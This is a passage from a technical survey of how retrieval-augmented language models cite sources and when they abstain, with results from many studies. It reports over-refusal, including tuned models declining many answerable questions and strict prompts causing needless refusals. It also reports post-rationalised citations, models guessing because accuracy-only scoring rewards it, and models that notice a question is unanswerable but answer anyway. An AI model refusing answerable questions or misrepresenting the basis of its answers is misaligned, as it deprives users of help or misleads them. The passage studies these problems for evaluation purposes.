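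This raised Qwen3-8B's F1 on the ambiguous factual questions from 34 to 75 for choosing the right document, and from 13 to 55 for choosing the right words within it. On biomedical questions, F1 for choosing the right words rose from 6 to 17, but F1 for choosing the right document fell from 58 to 43. The model was also biased towards documents near the start of the prompt. When it had five biomedical documents to choose from, 82% of its citations were to the first two.

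If the model produces no valid quotation after several attempts, the program returns a message that it cannot answer from the documents. This happened for about 40% of the factual questions. A user would probably take the message to mean that the documents contain no answer, when the model may only have failed to follow the format.

A looser version lets the model write freely, then replaces a near-quotation with the most similar text in the document if at least 70% of the words overlap. It found the right words more often on the factual questions, with an F1 of 62. But this repair could hide an error in a number. If the model quoted clause 1 with "21 days", the overlap with the real clause would be about 87%, and the program would silently change the quotation to "28 days", while the model's own sentence beside it might still give 21.

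Without such a program, models often fail to copy text exactly. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce specified passages word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the large models tested, copied only 56% of contract clauses exactly. Models typically swapped a word in the middle or failed to stop at the right place. The study's tool, CopyGen, decides at each point whether to copy, proposes a stretch of source text, and accepts as much of it as passes a check on each token. It raised the rate of exact copies from 52% to 70% on average across four kinds of text and three small models, but only from 14% to 24% for contract clauses. Fine-tuning the small models on the task raised their rate for contract clauses to between 90% and 99%.

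An exact quotation can also mislead if it starts too late or stops too early. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit subject to exceptions, and a quotation that begins after the "except as provided" clause would be accurate but omit them.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) goes furthest and builds its answers entirely from extracts of research papers. Its title includes the term "hallucination-free", and the system writes no factual sentences of its own. But about 35% of the words its own extraction model selected were outside the passages annotators had marked, and the model missed about 55% of the words inside them.

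| Rule | Errors it excludes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only retrieved documents | Invented sources | A real document that does not support the claim |
| Quote only exact text | Invented or altered quotations | The wrong passage, a missing exception, or a claim that goes beyond its quotation |
| Answer only in extracts | False statements in the model's own words | Irrelevant or incomplete extracts, or an outdated text |

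### Did the passage produce the answer?

A model might know from its training data that the limit is 28 days, write that, and then look for a passage to cite. If it picks clause 1, the citation is correct, but the clause played no part in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and helped to cause it.

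One study tested Command R+, a model built for RAG, by adding a few words from one of its answers to the end of a different passage and asking the same question again. A model that relied on the passage it first cited should not have changed its citation. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

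Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the extra words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about the actor. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. On three sets of Wikipedia questions, between 9% and 15% of citations moved to a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, compared with 3% on a set based on web pages.

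The control mattered most for passages that the answer already cited. Without the extra words, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the test had selected them for being cited. With the extra words, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look alarming without the control. The 55% for Command R+ came from passages of this kind and had no control, so it is hard to interpret.

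Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model, with rewards mainly for correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about seven points. The agents worked from five fixed passages instead of running their own searches, so the result may not hold for their normal use. Still, the result makes sense because their rewards did not depend on which passage they cited. Khan and Bhuyan propose running the test during training and penalising the model when its citation follows the added words, but they have not tried it.

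The paper acknowledges a second possible reading of the test. A model told to answer from the passages arguably has some basis for citing the altered passage, since the words now appear in it. That argument is weak for the cartoon, because four words without the film's title do not establish who played the Joker in it.

Someone who checks a citation and finds that the clause supports the answer can rely on it, whether the model took the answer from the clause or from memory. The difference matters more when the law changes. Suppose the limit rises from 28 to 35 days and the developer updates the collection. A model that reads clause 1 will answer 35, while one that answers from memory will still give 28 and cite a clause that contradicts it. One condition Wallat and colleagues list is that altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer or the evidence behind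 it. Neither experiment tested this. A developer could do so before the law changes by editing the number of days in a copy of the regulation and asking the same question again.

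## When a system should abstain

If the developer deleted clause 1 of the permit regulation instead of editing it, no number of days would be correct. The system should then abstain, which means declining to answer all or part of the question and saying that the basis for an answer is missing.

Other replies can look like abstention. Suppose someone asks how long they have to appeal a permit refusal, and the collection contains nothing about appeals.

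| Reply | Type |
|---|---|
| "I found no time limit for appeals in these documents." | Abstention |
| "It is probably about 28 days." | Hedging, which still gives the user an unsourced number to act on |
| "I cannot give legal advice. Please consult a lawyer." | Generic disclaimer, which tells the user nothing about the documents |
| "You cannot appeal against the refusal of a permit." | Premise denial, which treats silence as a statement of law |

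If the collection did contain clause 1, the first reply would be an over-refusal, meaning an abstention when the collection has the answer. Its wording would be identical to that of a correct abstention, so a grader has to know what is in the collection to tell them apart.

### Premise denial

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests models with questions about the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding items. Models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on the item until that July. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, and that it would need to know whether a copper one exists. Llama 3.3 70B, running without search, made up the answer 8. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor is "not a recognized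 item in the game" and therefore provides 0 points, then gave the figure for golden armor.

Qwen's reply is a premise denial. Thakur and colleagues would classify it that way even if the item did not exist, because the model lacked the information to establish that. A person who knows about the new item can dismiss the reply, but an AI agent that receives it may not notice the problem. In law the mistake can be harmful, since someone who believes that no appeal exists will not look for the deadline.

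A plain "no" is justified if the source is complete, as with the airline's timetable. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a rule for evidence *E* that does not mention what the question *q* is about. If *S*(*q*) is the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) the scope of the evidence, the right answer is

$$y=\begin{cases}\text{no} & \text{if } E \text{ covers } S(E) \text{ completely and } S(q)\subseteq S(E)\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

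Suppose a user asks whether the Warnings and Precautions section of a drug label mentions seizures. If the system has the full section and it doesn't mention them, the answer is "no". If the system has only the label's Highlights summary or one subsection, and finds no mention of seizures there, the answer is "unknown". Even a justified "no" describes only the label and does not show that the drug never causes seizures.

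The models that Min and colleagues tested often answered "no" when a source was incomplete, especially if the source only implied that it was. Prompts that reduced these false "no" answers mostly led to more needless "unknown" ones. Fact-checking programs can also treat a claim as false because the evidence doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) therefore instructs its checking model to mark a claim as refuted only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it.

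### Which reply fits which situation

Taranukhin and Shwartz distinguish six ways to respond to a legal question: answer, narrow the claim, ask for facts, warn, abstain, or correct a false premise. One reply can combine several.

| Situation | Suitable reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus is silent | Decline that claim and say what the search covered | A monograph sets no limit for a certain impurity, and a user asks how much is allowed |
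| The search failed | Search again, then warn that the text may exist | The search finds a regulation's fees but not its appeal clause |
| Authorities conflict | Narrow the claim and report the conflict | Appeals courts disagree on whether a judge may extend a deadline |
| The question lacks facts | Ask, or give a conditional answer | A tenant without heating asks for a filing deadline but names no place |
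| The premise is false | Correct it, then answer what remains | A user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision |

When a search finds no answer, a model often can't tell whether the corpus lacks one or the search missed it. *RefusalBench* (2025) pairs the question "What was the ruling?" with the passage "The jury deliberated for two days." The passage is on topic but doesn't give the outcome, which in a real collection might be in the next paragraph. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the search missed the target passage for 9% of the questions answerable from the wiki. It is therefore safer to write "I found no limit" than "there is no limit", unless a program has checked every entry.

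Taranukhin and Shwartz illustrate conflicting authorities with a user who asks whether the appeal deadline in Bankruptcy Rule 8002 is jurisdictional, which would mean that a court has no power to hear a late appeal. The rule gives the deadline, but the deadline's legal effect depends on a statute and on the decisions of the regional appeals court. A good reply can state the deadline and explain what the user still has to check, but it should not present one side of an open dispute as settled law.

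Missing facts rarely justify a refusal. Taranukhin and Shwartz's model reply to the tenant offers to explain the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which studies reasoning problems with a missing premise, also favors questions and conditional answers over generic refusals. If the permit applicant had not mentioned the hospital, a conditional answer could be: "You have 28 days from the date of the notice, or from your discharge if you were an in-patient on that date." This saves the user a second message. It would not work for the tenant, because the reply would have to list the rules of every state.

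Correcting a premise requires evidence against it. The published decision shows that Ginsburg joined the majority, so the system can state this and name the four justices who dissented. A premise denial lacks such evidence.

Models are more likely to overlook an unsupported premise if they can use it in a calculation. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported statements to problems. Some could be used in a calculation, such as that Wendi sells each item for $3, and others could not, such as that she was born in Ohio. All four models in the study questioned the first kind far less often. A user who asks "Since I have 35 days to appeal, what is my deadline?" also gives the model a number to use, and may get a correct calculation based on the wrong limit.

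### How sure the system must be

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,L$$

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With *L* = 0 the threshold is 0, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. The threshold rises to 50% with *L* = 1 and to 90% with *L* = 9. With *L* = 9, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and one with a 95% chance scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 on average.

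Scoring by accuracy alone sets *L* = 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, however uncertain the model is, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. The proof also covers models with a search tool, which still score better by guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

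*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, shows the effect on two OpenAI models from 2025. The table gives the models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns show points per 100 questions, calculated with the formula.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 9 |
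|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −670.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −171.2 |

o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it was wrong more than three times as often as the other model. With either penalty, a program that declined every question would have scored higher than both models.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. But in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero when the instructions set the penalty *L* at 3 or 9, because they still answered too many questions incorrectly instead of abstaining.

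Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so the developer has to choose one. A single number is a simplification, because some errors are worse than others. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which deals with scientific claims, treats wrongly supporting a claim as a worse error than wrongly rejecting one. The same would apply to a claim that two medicines are safe to take together.

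### Coverage and the error rate

Two numbers describe how a system behaves at a given threshold:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{questions asked}}\qquad \text{selective error}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

Suppose a system receives ten questions and estimates its chances of answering them correctly at 99%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 35% and 20%. If it answered all ten, it would get the fifth, eighth and tenth wrong.

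| Answers only above | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error | Score, *L* = 0 | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 6 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 6 | 5 | −3 |
| 0% | 7 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 7 | 4 | −20 |

Each threshold gets the best score under its corresponding penalty. Selective error is zero up to 40% coverage, then rises to 14% at 70% coverage and 30% at full coverage. If the estimates were unrelated to the truth, abstaining more would not reduce the error rate, which would average around 30% at any coverage. A vendor that advertises an error rate of zero should therefore also report how many questions its system declined.

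### Confidence without a source

A system restricted to a closed corpus should answer only when it has found a text that supports the claim, even if its confidence passes the threshold. Suppose the search finds no clause on appeals, but the model recalls a limit of 28 days and assigns it a 99% probability of being correct. The threshold rule favours answering, even with *L* = 9, but the system should abstain because it has no supporting text. The recalled limit may also be out of date. The system can still use it to search again, for instance for "28 days".

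To apply this condition, a program has to judge whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can run it before replying. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

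Joren and colleagues used these labels to sort models' errors. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases, partly from memory and partly by luck on yes-or-no questions. They often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Retrieval also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, declined to answer 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them.

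Newer models may behave differently. In Thakur and colleagues' 2026 tests, a single search made correct abstention significantly more common in 38 of 40 set-ups. The two results are not directly comparable, because Joren and colleagues counted every abstention, while Thakur and colleagues counted only abstentions on unanswerable questions.

Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the answers the system gave, the share that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Losing correct answers matters less with a closed corpus, because a correct answer from memory is still ungrounded. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) likewise treats sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, regardless of which model reads them.

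The test has a serious gap for sources of record. Context can count as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so the outdated clause with a 21-day limit would pass. Clause 1 alone would probably also pass for the hospital patient. The test can detect a missing answer, but not a rule elsewhere that changes the answer.

### How strict the duty should be

The main argument for a strict duty to abstain is that many users can't catch an error. Lawyers can verify a citation, but Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that people without a lawyer may treat the answer as the best guidance available. Someone given the wrong deadline might discover the error only after losing the right to appeal.

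These are also the people a refusal hurts most. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. It found that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92% of their civil legal problems. Advice to consult a lawyer does little for them. Similarly, if the system has already found the warning on a drug's label, "ask your pharmacist" is no help to someone who cannot reach one at night.

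The threshold rule can include this cost. If abstaining costs the user *A* points instead of 0, answering pays when

$$p>\frac{L-A}{1+L}$$

With *L* = 9 and *A* = 2, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. This is a reason to answer more often, especially when the system has been given the supporting text, but it does not justify unsupported claims in a system that promises to answer only from its texts. Strict instructions can cause a system to refuse even when it has been given that text. When Thakur and colleagues used the *RefusalBench* prompt, which tells models to answer only from the passages, the models declined many questions that the wiki could answer. Some of these refusals may have been proper, since the search did not always find the right passage.

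Much of the conflict disappears if the duty applies to each claim rather than to the whole reply. Taranukhin and Shwartz would have a system withhold only the claims that lack support and answer the rest. In high-risk matters, their scoring still penalizes unsupported claims more than excessive refusals. A reply that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for its choice of response, while one that refuses everything when it could have given a useful partial answer can get limited credit.

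Suppose the hospital patient asks on 5 April and the search finds only clause 1. A full refusal would withhold the general rule, while "your deadline was 31 March" would ignore a possible exception. A better reply would be: "The general limit is 28 days from the date of the notice (clause 1), which would have ended on 31 March. I could not find whether a hospital stay changes this, so you may still be in time. I suggest asking the council today whether an exception applies."

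## Training models to abstain and what it costs

A prompt can ask a model to abstain, but it gives the developer poor control over when the model does so. Song, Sim and colleagues found in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) that prompts meant to keep models to their documents made them either refuse too often or answer too readily. Developers can instead train the model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and add a program that decides which answers to show. A system could catch every question it should decline by declining all of them, so the hard part is keeping the answers that the texts support.

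### Examples of "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) used supervised fine-tuning, first testing a model on questions with known answers to find which ones it got wrong. One version replaced the answers to those questions with phrases such as "I do not know the answer" and fine-tuned the model on the result. The main version kept the right answers and added a phrase stating whether the model was sure. The version with replaced answers refused a very high share of unanswerable test questions, while an ordinarily fine-tuned model made up answers. These models had 3 to 13 billion weights and answered from memory. The labels recorded what one model knew, so they don't indicate whether a document contains the answer.

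Changing a small share of the training examples can make a model abstain more or less often. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used a statistical estimate to pick the 2.5% of a fine-tuning set most closely linked to abstention, and rewrote only the responses. In four small models, rewriting them as refusals raised abstention on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as answers lowered it. Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. A developer who fine-tunes a model for another purpose on data full of confident answers could therefore accidentally make it abstain less.

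### Refusals that depend on the documents

A system that answers from documents should answer a question when the documents it is given support an answer, and refuse the same question when they don't. Song and colleagues built a training set, Trust-Align, to teach this. They took about 10,000 questions from three public datasets, searched the web for each, and found five documents that covered the known answer as well as the top hundred results did. They combined useful and useless documents in different ways to make about 70,000 pairs, each with a question and a set of documents. To make a question unanswerable, they supplied only documents that resembled the useful ones but did not contain the answer.

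If the documents supported at least one claim in the known answer, GPT-4 wrote the chosen response by combining the claims and adding citations. Otherwise, the chosen response was a stock apology for not finding an answer in the search results. The rejected responses came from a small fine-tuned model, which made mistakes on about 41,000 of the pairs. Some responses contained several mistakes.

| Mistake | Responses |
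|---|---|
| Leaves out expected claims | 14,783 |
| Answers although the documents fall short | 13,067 |
| Adds redundant citations | 12,656 |
| Cites documents that do not support the statement | 9,592 |
| Refuses although the documents contain an answer | 8,786 |

Song and colleagues kept the worst half, about 19,000 pairs, and trained on them with the preference loss described earlier. Unsupported answers outnumbered needless refusals in these pairs by about three to two, which may have biased the training towards refusing.

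The rule for calling a question answerable is lenient. Suppose the full answer to the hospital patient makes two claims, that the limit is 28 days and that it starts on the day of discharge, but the documents include only clause 1 of the permit regulation. That clause supports one of the claims, so the question counts as answerable, and the model never learns to mention that the other claim is unsupported.

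The trained models beat competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, on a combined score for refusals, correctness and citations. The correctness component counts only claims that the documents contain, so adding true facts from memory does not raise the score.

### A reward for naming what is missing

The refusal in Trust-Align is the same generic message whatever the question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for also explaining why it cannot answer. One of its example questions asks for the value of *x*² + *y* without defining *y*, and a useful refusal would point that out.

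They first fine-tuned a model with three billion weights on 4,600 worked examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written. Then they applied GRPO to mathematical questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. A small language model compared each explanation with a reference. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Question | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
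| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", right explanation | 1 |

The penalty of −1 for refusing an answerable question discourages needless refusals, but it also makes a wrong guess score higher than "I don't know" on those questions. The reward therefore trains a model to spot defective questions but not to say when it can't solve a sound one.

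Let *u* be the chance that a question is unanswerable, *p* the chance of answering it correctly if it is answerable, and *c* the chance that the explanation is right. Abstaining then earns more on average if

$$u>\frac{1+p}{1+p+0.3+0.7c}$$

When *p* is 50%, a model that is certain to correctly name the missing information should abstain once *u* passes 60%. If its explanation is certain to be wrong, the threshold is 83%. A model that suspects information is missing but cannot tell what it is often does better by answering.

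### Deciding which answers to show

A selector leaves the answering model alone and estimates whether each answer is right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights that answered short factual questions from memory. For a required confidence τ, they scored each response as

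$$R_\tau=\begin{cases}1-\tau & \text{correct answer}\\ -\tau & \text{wrong answer}\\ 0 & \text{abstention}\end{cases}$$

This is the earlier threshold rule on a different scale, with τ as the threshold.

The selector is a small add-on trained to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is right. For its training data, the model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 questions, and each answer was marked right or wrong by matching it against a reference answer. A further 500 questions were used to convert the selector's scores into probabilities. The system shows an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeds the threshold τ. The alternative, which required no add-on, was to ask the original model whether its own answer was true and convert that score in the same way.

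The results below combine thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The selector learned from the training questions in TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Natural Questions (NQ) tested whether the selector worked on a different set. "Error" is the share of shown answers that were wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error | TriviaQA score | NQ coverage | NQ error | NQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
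| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Model judges its own answer | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than self-judgement and made fewer mistakes. Most of the extra coverage came at the stricter threshold, where self-judgement showed 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector showed about a fifth. At the 0.65 threshold, both showed roughly 40%, but the error rate was 16.2% with the selector, compared with 23.0% with self-judgement.

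Every method scored below zero on NQ, so a system that always abstained would have done better. The scores were low partly because the grading was harsh. A person reviewed a sample of 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that the matching program had marked wrong. Correcting these grades brought the selector's NQ score close to zero, but not above it.

The changes to reinforcement learning that Terven and colleagues tried helped in some runs and hurt in others. One likely reason is that training compares each response with others to the same question. If none of them abstain, a correct answer scores exactly 1 point more than a wrong one whatever τ is, so the penalty cancels out and the model learns nothing about when to abstain. The experiment was also small, with 504 training questions per run, so it does not show that reinforcement learning cannot work.

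A selector for a closed corpus would have to read the retrieved passages too. Otherwise it would approve correct answers that came from memory.

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training and tests whether an answer depends on the evidence. A program finds the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and passages and replaces each with an invented one of the same type. The model answers again, and the program changes the invented names in the new answer back to the real ones. After three rounds, the system keeps the original answer only if at least two of the new answers agree with it.

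One question was what position Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage stated only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" all five times, and the passage narrowly passed a sufficiency check. When the program replaced Bale with invented players, the model answered "winger" once and gave no-information responses twice, so the system abstained.

With GPT-5.1, the method abstained on 70.1% of questions in a test where none could be answered, compared with 5.1% for a plain prompt. It abstained on only 0.3% of questions in HotpotQA, where the questions have answers. Nguyen and colleagues also report that it abstained on 71% of 200 hard cases, compared with 9% for checking whether repeated answers agree and 11% for the sufficiency check. But they chose cases that had misled those two checks, so the comparison favors their method. The best of the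 methods not used to select the cases abstained on 31%.

The method would not protect the hospital patient. If the search found only clause 1, the answer would follow that clause faithfully no matter how often the program changed the names. The program also changes dates but not ordinary numbers, so it could not test whether "28 days" came from the text.

### Questions about things that are not in the corpus yet

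DeclineCraft, a Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues, shows how ordinary models behave under the same conditions as models trained to abstain. It has 700 questions that the March 2025 wiki can answer and 300 about items whose pages were added later. Each question opens with a short scenario from the old wiki, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. The scenario leads the search to familiar pages that lack the needed fact. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4% on average.

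A model abstains correctly if it responds to an unanswerable question by acknowledging that it lacks the answer, without guessing or denying that the item exists. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without extended thinking, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This made 40 set-ups. The table gives averages. In the accuracy score, a partly correct answer counts for half a point and an abstention for none.

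| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search helped with both kinds of question. Correct abstention rose significantly in the 38 of 40 set-ups mentioned earlier and fell significantly in none. Without a search, Llama 3.3 70B had invented a value for copper horse armor. It abstained when its passages listed the other versions, probably because the list showed that copper was missing.

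Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention, although larger models answered more accurately. After one search, the correct abstention rate ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion weights, to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. Gemma 4, with 31 billion weights, reached 83.3%. Gemini also declined a fifth of the answerable questions, while Gemma declined about 4%. Budget limits kept the largest proprietary models out of the test, so the finding may not extend to them.

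### Searching again

The final column of the table shows results when a model could request up to two more searches if it rated its passages insufficient. This option significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 set-ups and raised it in none. On average, correct abstention fell by 10 points, while accuracy rose by less than one point.

The Sulfur Cube, a creature introduced after the corpus was compiled, has twelve variants. When GPT-OSS 120B had to name them from memory, it made up three. It abstained after one search, but after further searches it found the page on the Magma Cube, wrote that this creature is "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'", and listed three sizes.

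Retrieving more text may be part of the reason models fail to abstain. For 11 models, raising the number of passages in a single search from five to ten lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%, and repeated searching lowered it to 44.9%. Rewriting the query and reranking the results also lowered it slightly for all 12 models tested. Better search finds passages that look more relevant, and models are most likely to misuse those passages when the corpus has no answer.

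In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that access to a search tool improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24% but reduced correct abstention by 12.8%, both relative to the starting levels. A large part of the reduction came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Their unanswerable questions were also of a different kind, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. A model can detect the flaw in those questions without any documents, so a search mostly adds distractions, whereas a question about copper horse armor contains no sign that the item is too new.

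The two studies agree about the effect of repeated searching. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini run more searches, up to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, but its abstention kept getting worse. Abstention improved when the search returned evidence against the question itself, such as text contradicting its premise.

Legal questions often need more than one lookup. Following stored links between rules and their definitions should be safer than running more similarity searches, which can return passages that are similar but wrong. Neither study tested stored links.

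### Thinking for longer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated facts. Larger models were little better at abstaining than small ones. Training models to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the usual subjects of such training.

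DeclineCraft allows a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run with thinking on or off. Without a search, thinking lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. The drop was significant for 8 of the 13 models, and no model showed a significant increase. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. In total, 372 abstentions turned into denials when thinking was on, while only 51 changed the other way.

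After one search, thinking had almost no effect on average, but only because the six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points from it while the other seven lost 11.6. Qwen3 32B had both thinking and search results when it said that copper horse armor was not a recognised item. Its overall rate was about 52% with or without thinking.

A model can fail to abstain even after detecting that a question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem has no solution but do not express this in their answers. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, give the example of a 36-minute payphone call. The question states the price per minute after the sixteenth minute but not before it. Models often identify the missing price in their reasoning, then assume one and give a total. Qwen3-4B still gave an answer in more than 40% of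 cases where it had identified such a gap.

Their remedy uses this one question and no labels. A frozen copy of the model receives a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain. The model in training writes responses without the instruction, and each update moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of the instructed copy. The loss for a response *y* of *T* tokens to question *x*, with instruction *c*, is

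$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{0}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where *D*_KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, π with subscript θ is the model in training and π with subscript 0 is the frozen copy. Ten updates produced these results for Qwen3-4B:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: abstained |
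|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 0.6% | 74.8% |
| After training on one question | 87.1% | 3.2% | 86.1% |

When Li and Gu put the missing price back into the training question, the gain disappeared. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion weights, peaked at the fourth update and then abstained too often. The training harmed the larger models only slightly, but these questions are a few lines long and the model sees the full text. Li and Gu did not test the different task of recognizing that five retrieved passages lack a fact.

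### What tuned models stop answering

Thakur and colleagues also ran Trust-Align and Abstain-R1 on DeclineCraft with one search, along with the Qwen2.5 model each was trained from. The attempt rates of the two Qwen2.5 models are calculated from their accuracy scores.

| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
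| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Trust-Align 7B reached nearly 90% correct abstention, but it correctly answered only 24.5% of the 700 answerable questions, compared with 57.9% for its base model. It declined 401 of them, and these were not especially hard, since the base model scored 52.4% on them. The refusals also did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Trust-Align 7B scored 57.4% on the questions it attempted, while its base model scored 60.5% on those it attempted. A useful selector removes mainly wrong answers, as the one for TriviaQA did, but this training removed right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

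Abstain-R1 lost much less, but most of its gain came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the untrained model already reached 75.7% correct abstention while attempting 75.9% of the answerable questions. Training raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points. Without such tuning, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% correct abstention and attempted more questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that tuning moved models along the existing trade-off between the two rates rather than improving it. They tested three tuned models, all small.

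### How much a closed corpus excuses

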